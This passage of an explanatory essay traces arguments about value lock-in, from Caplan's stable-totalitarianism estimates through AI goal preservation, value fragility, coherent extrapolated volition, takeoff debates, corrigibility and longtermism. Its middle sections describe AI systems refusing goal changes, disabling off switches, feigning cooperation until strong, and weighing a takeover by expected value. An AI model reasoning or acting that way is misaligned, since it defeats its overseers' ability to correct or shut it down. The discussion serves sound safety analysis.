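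The motive for centralizing power that most worried Caplan was fear of catastrophe. People who believe that only great sacrifices can save the world may accept a central authority strong enough to impose them, and a totalitarian movement could later capture it. Caplan warned that uniting against threats to humanity might be more dangerous than the threats themselves. He made an exception for cases where humanity really was doomed without decisive action, but he thought such claims had usually been exaggerated.

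Bostrom had seen a singleton as a possible remedy for destructive competition. In correspondence with Caplan, he also suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Without a world government, a country or bloc that made a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might use it to subjugate the rest. Caplan answered that a world government would form democratically or not at all, because modern communications would stop anyone from monopolising a breakthrough long enough to subjugate the others. In his view, a democratic world government would therefore not prevent any conquest, and if it turned totalitarian, it would face none of the outside checks Bostrom had listed.

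Much of their disagreement depends on how long a technological lead can last. If leads are brief, Caplan's case for keeping many independent governments is strong. Competition between governments gives rulers a reason to treat people well, since people and capital can leave, and it lets everyone see which policies work. If one developer could pull far ahead, keeping many governments would offer less protection, because that developer might conquer them.

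AI enters Caplan's argument in that footnote exchange, and he brings it up only to doubt that it could deliver world domination. In his account, political union and some advances in biology or medicine would be enough for permanent rule, without AGI or superintelligence. He argues that individuals should be free to use these technologies and governments should face heavy scrutiny, because parents choosing their children's genes would want many different things, while a state might want only obedience.

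### Where the 5 per cent comes from

Caplan gives a 5 per cent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He also says how the figure would change under various conditions:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents remain free to choose | 3% |
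| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These are one economist's judgements, and he did not calculate them from data. He offers them to make disagreement precise and to force people to revise their views consistently as evidence arrives. He gives the number of countries much more weight than the regulation of genetic screening. Moving from many countries to one raises his probability 250-fold, while moving from unregulated to regulated screening roughly triples it.

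These numbers fit poorly with his claim that world government "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. If a single world state would carry a 25 per cent risk, and the total risk is only 5 per cent, he can give at most a 20 per cent chance to the number of countries falling to one. He might be thinking of a world government under which countries remain nominally independent, as EU members do. But then the number of countries would not have to fall, and a risk of 0.1 per cent looks too low for that case.

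The estimate also excludes a totalitarian country that never rules the world and a world split among three totalitarian blocs, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A government that lasted exactly a thousand years would qualify, so the estimate gives little guidance on whether a regime could last for millions of years. In an August 2008 post on Econlib, Caplan wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario and that anyone who feared for their own future after reading the chapter was taking him too seriously.

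### A lower estimate, with AI at the centre

AI plays a much larger part in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a 2024 overview from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on which problems to tackle in their careers. Dictators have tried to extend their lives before. Chinese emperors took immortality elixirs, Kim Il-Sung had blood transfusions from young North Koreans, and Kazakhstan's Nursultan Nazarbayev spent millions on longevity research that reportedly produced a yogurt drink. A ruler with advanced AI could instead leave a system like the one in MacAskill's example in charge of the army and the police. A regime with a lead in AI might also no longer have to choose between isolation and contact, because a country ahead of all its rivals has less need to learn from them.

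80,000 Hours nevertheless arrives at a low probability for roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses:

- a 25 per cent chance that technology, particularly AI, makes permanent entrenchment possible
- a 25 per cent chance that a leader or group then tries it
- a 5 per cent chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed

The product is about 0.3 per cent, or 1 in 330. Caplan's estimate of 5 per cent over ten centuries is close to this, at about 0.5 per cent per century if spread evenly. The agreement is weak evidence because both figures rest on judgement and describe different events.

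The result is sensitive to its inputs, and doubling all three would raise it to 2.5 per cent. The 25 per cent chance that anybody tries seems low for a century, given how many rulers have wanted to stay in power for ever. The last step also requires a decisive advantage over rivals, which a regime would not need to entrench itself within one large country. The calculation therefore seems to leave out much of the risk that a regime takes over a great power and entrenches itself there, which 80,000 Hours suggests may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

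80,000 Hours ranked stable totalitarianism below other problems mainly because of its low probability. It classed the problem as an "emerging challenge", one that could be extremely pressing but whose nature is unclear and whose solutions are undeveloped. War, resistance and failed successions brought down earlier regimes, and individuals can rarely influence these. The organisation knew of nobody who worked entirely on stable totalitarianism, though it guessed that groups doing related work, such as defending democratic institutions, spent between $10 million and $100 million.

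The estimate is low partly because the rest of the world is expected to resist. 80,000 Hours recognises that someone might work on the problem to make sure this resistance happens, so the 0.3 per cent figure is a poor measure of how safe people would be if nobody worked on it.

An undated menu on the 80,000 Hours website lists "AI-enabled power grabs" among the top areas to work on but does not feature stable totalitarianism. The menu is only a selection, so it does not show that the organisation has changed its estimate. The menu emphasises how someone might seize power with AI, whereas Caplan asked how a regime already in power could keep it.

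## Why did early AI writers think values had to be set correctly the first time?

Caplan's dictators eventually had to hand power to successors, who might not share their beliefs. In the early 2000s, a few writers on AI described a superintelligence that would control the world directly and never need a successor, because it could keep itself running. It would also have its own reasons to keep its goals unchanged, so its builders might get only one chance to choose those goals.

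Early AI writers argued that the first superintelligence would gain overwhelming power quickly, before anyone could build a rival. It would then protect its goals, because it would judge every proposed change by the goals it already had. Whatever goals it started with would therefore become permanent, whether its makers chose them carefully or put them in by mistake.

In this scenario, no one has to want a permanent order, because a team that only wanted a better factory manager could determine the far future by accident. The leaders of the bad world governments that Bostrom and Caplan imagined, by contrast, meant to stay in power. If the claims about power and goals are right, the lock-in argument's premise about motive is therefore much easier to satisfy.

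### How one machine could get so far ahead

Much of the early argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that AI might improve far past the human level very quickly by human standards, because an AI can rewrite its own software and add hardware, and transistors work much faster than neurons. He therefore rejected any safety measure that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, since these might work at first and fail later. He also advised designers to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force.

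Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that going from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days. That step looked much easier to him than reaching human-level AI from the technology of the time. A superintelligence would then speed up all other research, including research on weapons that could disarm a nuclear power. Even if its makers confined it to an isolated computer and let it communicate only by text, it might persuade its handlers to release it.

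In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. He analysed the speed of progress with a simple ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While humans do the work, the effort grows slowly. Once the system does most of the work itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but only linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence.

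The speed of AI progress determines how much of an advantage a small head start gives. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every week, the leader is 26 doublings ahead, or about 67 million times as capable. Real progress would not be so regular, but the example shows why people who expect a sudden takeoff, a rapid rise from human-level AI to superintelligence, also tend to expect a single winner.

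An actor with a large advantage does not have to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to rule the world with them. Bostrom discussed this case and argued that an AI might lack the scruples, fear of risk and internal disagreements that restrain governments. If it used its advantage fully, it would be a singleton.

### Why the machine would keep its goals

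Suppose an AI's only goal is to make paperclips, and its programmers now want it to make stamps instead. The AI predicts the outcome of each option and scores it by its current goal. Keeping the paperclip goal scores 10 and adopting the stamp goal scores only 2, because a stamp-maker would produce few paperclips, so the AI refuses the change.

| | Score by the paperclip goal | Score by the stamp goal |
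|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 10 | 1 |
| Adopt the stamp goal | 2 | 9 |

The AI can predict that its future self would be delighted with the stamps. But the right-hand column plays no part in its decision, because it does not care about stamps when it makes the choice. In symbols, it picks the option *a* with the highest value of

E[U_now | a]

where U_now is its present utility function, the rule that gives each outcome a score, and E is the expected value. It uses this rule even when one of the options is to replace U_now.

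Bostrom made the same argument in words and called the point "elementary". Someone who wants X will not deliberately become someone who wants Y if that makes X less likely. He found this reassuring as well as alarming. A true friend wants to go on caring about you, so a superintelligence that starts out friendly will not deliberately stop being friendly.

Keeping a goal is an instrumental aim, one that helps with almost any final goal, and programmers do not have to build it in. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro grouped it with self-protection and acquiring resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in sufficiently advanced AI of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". His example in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) is a chess-playing robot that resists an attempt to make it play checkers too, because it would then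 play less chess.

With different scores, the paperclip AI would accept the change. If the programmers credibly threaten to destroy it unless it changes, refusing might score 0 while accepting still scores 2. Omohundro gives similar cases, such as a defeated military system that accepts new goals to preserve some of its old ones, or a poor system that takes payment to promote a marketer's products. In a 2008 talk, published as Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, he added the case of an agent that makes itself want revenge even when revenge leaves it worse off, and reveals this to deter attackers. All these agents give up a goal only because doing so serves that goal better than the alternatives.

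### What this assumes about goals

The calculation requires an AI whose goal is distinct from the rest of its thinking, so that "changing the goal" means something definite. The goal must also cover what happens after the change. A program whose goal covers only its next chess move has no reason to resist a change that takes effect tomorrow. Finally, the AI must predict what its altered self would do and choose its actions by comparing such predictions.

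What the goal refers to also matters. Omohundro imagines a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can just raise the number and stop playing, but altering the register achieves nothing if its goal is to win actual games.

Bostrom similarly limited his argument to a superintelligence with a "definite, declarative goal-structure" and a clearly identified top goal. People have many competing drives and may have no top goal, so the argument need not apply to them. Bostrom recommended building superintelligence with an explicit top goal because that goal would then be stable.

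Omohundro thought advanced AIs would come to behave as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function, even if they didn't begin that way. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. You could travel in circles forever, spending money on every trip without ending up anywhere better. A self-improving AI would want to remove such flaws, and a theorem in economics implies that an agent without them behaves as Omohundro described.

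This is a good argument against circular preferences, but it does not restrict what the preferences are about. An AI could consistently prefer to do whatever its makers currently ask. It would have no reason to resist a new request, because obeying it would be what the AI already wanted. Omohundro's argument therefore shows only that an AI with a fixed goal about the world will usually resist correction, not that every rational AI will.

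An AI might also have to learn its goal, since nobody could write out a complicated one in full. While it is still learning, it has no settled goal to defend and can treat a correction as information about what the goal is. But the rule for what counts as evidence about the goal stays fixed, and if that rule is wrong, the AI may defend it just as it would have defended a goal of making paperclips.

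The argument also covers only deliberate changes. An AI that wants to keep its goal can still damage it by accident when it rewrites itself. For this reason, Omohundro expects it to study itself carefully before making changes, but it could still make mistakes. If its values drifted anyway, the original goal would not be final, though the AI's makers would have no control over what replaced it.

### Why a small mistake looked so costly

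If a superintelligence will keep whatever goal it has, the outcome depends heavily on how close that goal is to a good one. In Bostrom's extreme example, a machine built to make paperclips converts the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He also feared a false utopia that people would approve of at first but that would have irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

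Yudkowsky's January 2009 blog post *Value is Fragile* argues that nearly correct goals could lead to a future almost as bad as one full of paperclips. A mind with every human value except boredom, the desire not to repeat the same thing endlessly, might find the best experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery but not real discoveries could give itself the feeling and discover nothing. A third mind might make real discoveries without being conscious, so nobody would enjoy them, though Yudkowsky was unsure whether such a mind is possible.

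Leaving one value out of an AI's goal could do far more damage if the AI is powerful. Suppose the value of a future is P × N, where P and N are the resources devoted to pleasure and novelty, and there are 100 units to divide. An even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500. An AI that controls all the resources and whose goal includes only pleasure would put all 100 units there, giving 100 × 0 = 0. A weaker AI with the same goal might manage to move only 10 units from novelty to pleasure, giving 60 × 40 = 2,400, a loss of 4 per cent.

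The result also depends on how the values combine. If the value of the future were P + N, the total would be 100 however the AI divided the resources, and leaving out novelty would not reduce it. Yudkowsky claims that at least a few human values are like factors in a multiplication, so losing any one leaves almost no value. His examples make this plausible, but they do not show how many such values there are or how likely a competent team would be to miss one.

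Some mistakes are also less dangerous than others. *On the fragility of values*, a later post, argues that an AI maximising the sum of a full set of human values and some unrelated goal would still create a good world, given a modest assumption about how the two trade off. On this view, values are fragile while they are being defined but fairly robust once the definition is complete. A comment on the post adds that a world can produce plenty of something that nobody is trying to maximise, as the modern world does with carbon dioxide.

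Answering a common objection, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would see endless repetition as pointless only if it already disliked repetition. An efficient agent explores until it finds a good option and then sticks with it. He thinks the human desire for constant novelty is a peculiarity of our evolution. Caplan, who rejects other parts of the case, agreed in a reply to Yudkowsky that AIs are not "automatically nice".

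In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky later made explicit an assumption that connects fragility to having one attempt. He considers an AI that cannot consult humans after it is built, so it must start with a large amount of information about what people value. If it could keep asking, its makers could leave much of that information out at first.

The fragility argument also applies to differences between people's values. If a small difference in values can ruin a future, a machine that perfectly carries out one person's values might produce a world that other people find worthless. Careful value loading, which means giving an AI the intended values as its goals, would not solve this, because somebody would still have to decide whose values to load.

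### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) wanted to avoid writing a list of moral principles into an AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he recalls that his first thought was, "What if the programmers don't get it right on the first try?" An AI with a constant utility function would not let anyone fix the mistake. He also thought that programmers had no special right to decide for everyone else, and that later generations might be appalled by principles that seem obviously right today, just as we are appalled by slavery.

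His proposal starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful friend who knew this would not just hand him box A. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would want if he knew the facts, and proposes applying the idea to all of humanity. The AI would proceed roughly as follows:

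1. It models the minds of the people alive today in as much detail as it needs.
2. It predicts what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together".
3. It estimates how far it can trust each prediction. It gives less weight to wishes that are unpredictable or contradictory, or that people today could not understand even with an explanation.
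4. It looks for wishes on which many of these extrapolated people agree and few strongly disagree.
5. It acts on those wishes, which may include a wish to replace the whole procedure with a different one.

Better information resolves some disagreements. *Creating Friendly AI* describes a hypothetical planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, although both parties ultimately want fewer deaths. An AI could settle the dispute by finding out which side is safer. Other wishes change when people become more like the people they want to be. If Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, the AI would not count the murder as part of his volition.

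For Yudkowsky, agreement depended on how strong and clear people's preferences were, as well as how many people held them. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. He also wanted it to be easier to block an action than to approve one. For example, if our distant descendants would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp, that is a good reason to protect existing cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with more of them. Later in the same essay, he worried that such rules might make it too hard for humanity to escape the programmers' choices, and he no longer wanted the starting design to require them.

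He called the procedure an "initial dynamic", a starting point that humanity could use to choose something else. The programmers would therefore not have to get it exactly right, as long as it was good enough to work out what people would prefer instead. If people's extrapolated wishes were too chaotic to yield an answer, the AI should shut down safely rather than guess.

### What the proposal still fixes

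The programmers would still decide whose wishes count at the start. Yudkowsky chose the humans alive today and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees, so chimpanzees would have no say in that decision. Infants are also a hard case, because a six-month-old has no wish to grow up into a normal adult, and an AI that extrapolated only the infant's own mind might turn that mind into something very strange.

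Yudkowsky considered letting an AI grant each person their own wishes separately, but rejected this as a starting point. Separate individuals could not rewrite the rules governing how they affect one another, so the programmers would have to get those rules right for ever on the first attempt. A collective procedure could still decide to give everyone independence. Yudkowsky admitted that it was also dangerous, because if 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent.

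The programmers would also have to define "knew more" and "the people we wished we were", and decide how far to extrapolate and in what order. Different reasonable definitions might lead to different final procedures, each acceptable by its own standards, so humanity's endorsement of the result would not show that the programmers had made the right choice. Yudkowsky said that handing the decision to humanity "is still a decision", and accepted that the programmers' decisions might have a huge effect on the future.

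*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates the difficulty by comparing a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt successfully and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to solve an abstract problem about patterns on a grid. To find out what the hunter-gatherer would want with modern knowledge, an AI would have to imagine an education that changes most of what he cares about. Different possible educations might give him different values. Yudkowsky's answer is to treat such predictions as uncertain and leave the options open. That makes the procedure safer, but it could also provide little guidance on the questions that matter most.

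As a last safeguard, the programmers might appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky let them reject the outcome but not adjust it, because a team that could adjust it would be taking over the world. If the outcome was bad, they could try perhaps three versions in total, which he described as about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6). But a judge could reject a good future because it looked shocking, just as people in 1800 might well have vetoed the year 2000.

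The procedure itself could also lock in values. Yudkowsky guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes might include a permanent bill of rights that would bind every later system, even if people changed their minds. He refused to write one because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong. His proposal therefore still allows a permanent choice, but changes who would make it and how well informed they would be.

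### Asking for what is right

In 2003, Bostrom suggested that people could ask a superintelligence how they themselves would judge an outcome after very long and careful thought. In *Superintelligence*, he called the general approach "indirect normativity". The AI's makers give it a standard or procedure for finding out which values to act on, instead of a list of values. Later writers on the long-run future proposed that people do this thinking themselves, in a "long reflection", before making irreversible choices.

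Coherent extrapolated volition is one version of indirect normativity. Another is moral rightness, under which the AI tries to do whatever is morally right and uses its superior intelligence to find out what that is. Its makers would not have to decide whose wishes count, since that is a moral question too. This approach could also lead to better results than following people's extrapolated wishes if those turned out to be cruel. But there may be no moral facts for the AI to find, and if there are, doing what is right might be terrible for us. For example, if the right action were to create as much pleasure as possible, the AI might have to convert our bodies into material that produces pleasure more efficiently.

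Bostrom therefore considered a weaker standard, moral permissibility. The AI would rule out morally wrong actions, then choose the remaining option that best fits humanity's extrapolated volition. This would allow people to survive even if their survival were not the best possible use of matter, as long as their survival was not morally wrong. If anything short of the best is morally wrong, however, the two standards require the same actions.

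| Proposal | What the AI would find out | What its makers would still fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of values | How to achieve them | The values themselves |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What people would want after learning and reflection | Whose wishes count at first, and how to extrapolate and combine them |
| Moral rightness | Which action is right | What "morally right" means, and the decision to follow morality wherever it leads |
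| Moral permissibility | Which actions are not wrong, and which of those people would prefer | What "wrong" means, and most of the choices needed for extrapolation |

All three indirect proposals reduce the influence of present-day opinions. An AI built in 1800 might have preserved slavery if its builders had listed their own values, but might have ended it if they had asked for the morally right action. But a mistake in the instructions for finding values could be as permanent as a mistake in a list of values, if the AI protects those instructions and nobody can overrule it.

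### Would there really be only one attempt?

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson criticized the idea that a project could gain power so quickly. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which claims it will use its tools to build better tools, and so on, until it overtakes the whole economy. He argued that investors would be right to doubt this. He compared UberTool's plan to that of Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing who hoped that better computer tools would speed up the invention of further tools. Engelbart's ideas were valuable, but his laboratory did not outgrow the rest of the world.

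Hanson thought progress usually comes from many small innovations by different groups, which copy and trade with one another. If AI developed this way, no project would get far enough ahead to impose its goals, and a mistake in one system would leave the others in place. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not improve the human brains that designed them, whereas an AI could improve the thinking it uses to make further improvements. He also pointed out that chimpanzees and humans have similarly designed brains but very different achievements. The disagreement was hard to settle because both sides relied on analogies with history or evolution, and no past event closely resembles a machine redesigning itself.

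In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky rejected the charge that his plan amounted to "declaring total war on the rest of humanity". He said the builders of a friendly AI would not give it their personal values. That answers a worry about the builders' intentions, but other people would still have to trust them to carry out a plan in which no one else had any further say.

Even a fairly fast takeoff might leave time to react. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out that if the takeoff lasted two years and people noticed the AI after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Whether people could destroy it would depend on how powerful it was by then and whether they recognised the danger.

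Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later made the gradual view more precise. In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, which is fast by ordinary standards. He argued that before anyone builds an AI capable of taking over the world, people will probably have built and used slightly weaker ones. The weaker systems would transform the economy, researchers would learn from them what goes wrong, and any new system would face strong competitors.

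This objection challenges the claim that one system will quickly become unstoppable. It also weakens the claim that there will be only one attempt, since people could learn from mistakes in weaker systems. But gradual progress is not enough if those systems give misleading evidence. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak because it expects its makers to shut it down otherwise, and pursues its real goal once it is strong enough. The first test of how it behaves with great power would then come when mistakes could no longer be corrected. Several AIs with similar faults might also take control together, even if none had a decisive advantage alone.

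An AI that is unsure of winning may choose to cooperate. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the choice depends on how much the AI expects to gain from conflict compared with cooperation. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 10, a failed one at 0, and peaceful trade with humans at 4. It will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 40 per cent. More generous terms would raise that threshold, and better defences would lower the AI's chance of success. Both measures give people more time, but the AI still has the wrong goal and may act on it once its chances improve.

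### Machines that accept correction

Another way to avoid having only one attempt is to build an AI that lets people change its goals. This challenges the claim that an AI would protect its goals, but not the claims about sudden power. Yudkowsky was already looking for such a design before 2004, when he wrote of wanting a "correctable utility function" that would stay correctable as the AI rewrote itself. Researchers later called this property corrigibility.

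One idea is to compensate the AI for a change of goal. In the earlier example, keeping the paperclip goal scored 10 and changing it scored 2. If the designers add 8 points whenever they change the goal, both options score 10, and the AI no longer has a reason to resist. But it also has no reason to maintain the mechanism for changing its goal, and might let it break. With a bonus of 9 points, changing the goal would score 11, so the AI might trick the designers into doing it. The bonus therefore has to stay exactly right as the AI's predictions change.

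A different approach makes the AI uncertain about what people want. Suppose it thinks a plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to them. Going ahead has an expected value of 0, and so does doing nothing. But if a person who knows the answer can stop the plan, the expected value of letting them decide is

½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

The AI now has a reason to keep the off switch working, because the switch serves the AI's own goal. That reason disappears once the AI is sure the plan is good. If it also thinks the person sometimes stops good plans by mistake, it may prefer to disable the switch. The method therefore works only if the AI stays uncertain for as long as people might have to correct it, and correctly understands what their corrections mean.

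These difficulties show that designers have to work to make AI correctable, not that it is impossible. This fits Omohundro's qualification that the drives appear unless somebody counteracts them. Developers now routinely revise their models' values, but this does not test whether a system with overwhelming power would accept such revisions. If it did, its initial values would no longer be final, and the long-run outcome would depend on who had the authority to change them. A single ruler with that authority could replace every official in Caplan's regime with an obedient machine.

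## How did lock-in enter the case for shaping the long-run future?

Longtermists started by asking what anyone alive today could do about the far future, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom had started by asking how much of the future a machine would control. Longtermists thought the far future could be enormously valuable, but most of what people do now seems to stop mattering after a while. If a charity cures a child's blindness, the child grows up to earn more, the parents have more free time, and other people benefit in turn, but nobody can say whether this will make the world better in a million years. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* examines the objection that distant effects may be so hard to predict that near-term effects should mainly decide what we do, however much the far future matters.

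Extinction is the clear exception, because nobody would be left to reverse it. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the worst thing about a nuclear war that killed everyone would be the loss of all later generations and their achievements. Preventing extinction therefore looked like a reliable way to affect the distant future, and lock-in gave longtermists a second way to do so.

### Trajectory changes

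In his philosophy dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) distinguished three kinds of benefit. He pictured the world's "trajectory" as a set of graphs of wealth, technology, happiness and so on over time. Curing a child's blindness has a proximate benefit, which is the child's better life. It may also speed up development, moving the world along the same curves a little faster. The third kind of benefit comes from a trajectory change, which alters the curves themselves.

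Thomas Edison's light bulb mostly sped up progress, because someone else would have invented it later. The US Constitution is a better candidate for a trajectory change. Its drafters could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote is hard to amend.

Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* later expressed this idea mathematically. It treats the value of the future as the area under a curve that shows how well things are going at each moment, and the value of changing the trajectory as the area between the old curve and the new one. If an ordinary century is worth 1, doubling the value of one century adds 1, while making each of 10,000 centuries 1 per cent better adds 100.

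Beckstead gave humanity at least a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it did, at least a 1 per cent chance of surviving for 100 trillion. Those figures imply an expected future of at least 10 billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then add 10,000 expected years of civilisation, whereas faster progress might gain a few decades.

The same multiplication applies to any change that lasts. Beckstead therefore rejected "Maxipok", Bostrom's rule of thumb that people should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. A permanent shift in values might make the future a hundredth or a thousandth better without averting any catastrophe. Such a shift would be worth less than saving humanity, but it might be much easier to achieve.

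All this assumes that later generations would not undo the change or make it themselves. Beckstead accepted that future people can usually solve any problem that we could solve for them. But if their values have changed, they may not see it as a problem, and if a convention has become entrenched, replacing it may take too much effort. His point about values resembles Caplan's about successors who believe in the system.

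Beckstead's historical examples don't show that anything lasts long enough for his argument. He acknowledged that he needed effects that lasted far longer than those in the standard cases of path dependence, such as the QWERTY keyboard. The US Constitution is less than 250 years old, and his expected future is about 40 million times as long. He also thought people could rarely predict which actions would change the trajectory, since nobody could have foreseen the influence of Jesus's life. He therefore favoured broad measures, such as better education, science and political systems.

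Even so, the distinction could change priorities. Beckstead came to think that reducing suffering on factory farms was much less important than he had believed, because he expected it to have little effect on the far future. But by his own reasoning about values, a campaign that permanently changed how people regard animals could matter a great deal.

Writers disagree about what counts as a trajectory change. Beckstead counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme example. *Past and future trajectory changes* excludes it and requires the effects to be "sticky". Preventing a permanent world dictatorship would therefore not count, since such a dictatorship is itself an existential catastrophe. A definition that excludes only the prevention of extinction is more useful for asking what matters besides survival.

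### Disasters that leave survivors

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) replaced his bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with four classes, which he defined by whether humanity reaches technological maturity:

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching it.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches it, perhaps because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
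- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches it, but in a way that is dismally and irreversibly flawed. For example, machines might replace people but lack consciousness, so that nobody enjoys what they build.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches it with good prospects, and later events permanently ruin them.

Bostrom puts stagnation and flawed realisation, in which people survive, in the same category as extinction, but only if they are permanent. As in 2002, he defines a permanent disaster without showing that one would last. His definition also requires the loss to be drastic, so it excludes the small, lasting differences that interested Beckstead.

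Ord called a civilisation locked into a terrible form an "unrecoverable dystopia", and classified such dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. In an enforced dystopia, only a few people want the world as it is, and they impose it on everyone else, as in Orwell's *1984*.

An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants but that people can't escape on their own. The blogger Scott Alexander imagines a society where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks the rules. Every citizen hates the system but obeys it because they fear the others.

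A desired dystopia is one that most people want because they fail to see what is wrong with it. They might perpetuate an injustice they do not recognise, or willingly replace themselves with machines that cannot feel.

These dystopias would last for different reasons. The rulers of an enforced dystopia have to solve Caplan's problem of finding loyal successors. An undesired dystopia needs no ruler, but it may collapse once people find a way to coordinate. A desired dystopia may need very little force, since few people would try to leave, but it lasts only if nobody persuades the rest that they are mistaken. It would also be the hardest for an outside observer to identify, because its inhabitants would insist that things were going well.

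### Security first, then reflection

Ord's remedy has three phases. Humanity first reaches "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low. It then begins a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best, and only after that tries to achieve its potential.

Existential security does not require zero risk. *What is existential security* quotes an example from Ord in which a constant risk of 1 per cent per century would give humanity another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent and so on, humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, because the risks would add up to only about 10 per cent however many centuries passed. The commentary adds that a constant risk could also be acceptable if it were tiny. A risk of one in 100 trillion each year would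 add up to about 1 per cent over a trillion years.

The long reflection might take tens of thousands of years, according to the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre quoted in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. People would use the time to work out what is ultimately of value before making an irreversible decision, such as whether to settle other stars.

The first two phases are in tension. Ord wants lasting safeguards that make it "almost impossible to fail", which is close to his definition of lock-in. He wants to make safety permanent while leaving values open, but the same institution might control both. To keep humanity's options open for 10,000 years, somebody would have to stop every group that wanted to launch a starship or build a dangerous AI. That would take something like a singleton, and Caplan's warning about world government would apply to it. Hanson titled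 a 2021 blog post on the subject "'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea".

*Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises another objection, that the strategy may not divide into two phases with one taking priority over the other. A government could reduce the risk of extinction by taking powers that it later uses to forbid reflection. So during the first phase, people would already have to protect their freedom to reflect later. AGI makes this more urgent, because whoever builds it may have to give it goals long before anyone has finished reflecting.

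### States that tend to last

The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argued in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that what matters most about the choices people make now is how they affect the far future, meaning everything after roughly the next hundred years. They compared spending on the far future with buying bednets against malaria, which save on average about one life per $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

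One of their smaller estimates of the future is 10¹⁴ lives, which assumes that humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. On that estimate, spending $100 would do as much good as spending it on bednets if it cut the chance of extinction by about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Their largest estimate, in which digital people fill the Milky Way, is 10⁴⁵ lives. The argument is barely weaker if such a vast future is unlikely, because even a 0.01 per cent chance of it would account for most of the average number of future lives.

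The large number of people who may live in the future supports the case for shaping it only if someone can influence the outcome. Greaves and MacAskill argue that this is possible because of persistent states, which a civilisation tends to stay in for an extremely long time after entering them. Extinction is one, and they argue that there are others. If two such states differ in value, changing the probability that the world enters the better one first changes the expected value of the future for as long as the state lasts.

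The possibility of lock-in partly answers the worry that long-run effects are too hard to predict. Someone trying to prevent a permanent dictatorship only has to judge how likely it is, how bad it would be and how long it would last, whereas someone who cures blindness would have to trace the consequences through millions of other lives to know the overall effect.

A simple example shows how the comparison with extinction works. Let a good future be worth 100, extinction 0, and a mediocre state that lasts for the whole future 40. One project moves 1 percentage point of probability from the mediocre state to the good one. Its expected benefit is

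0.01 × (100 − 40) = 0.6

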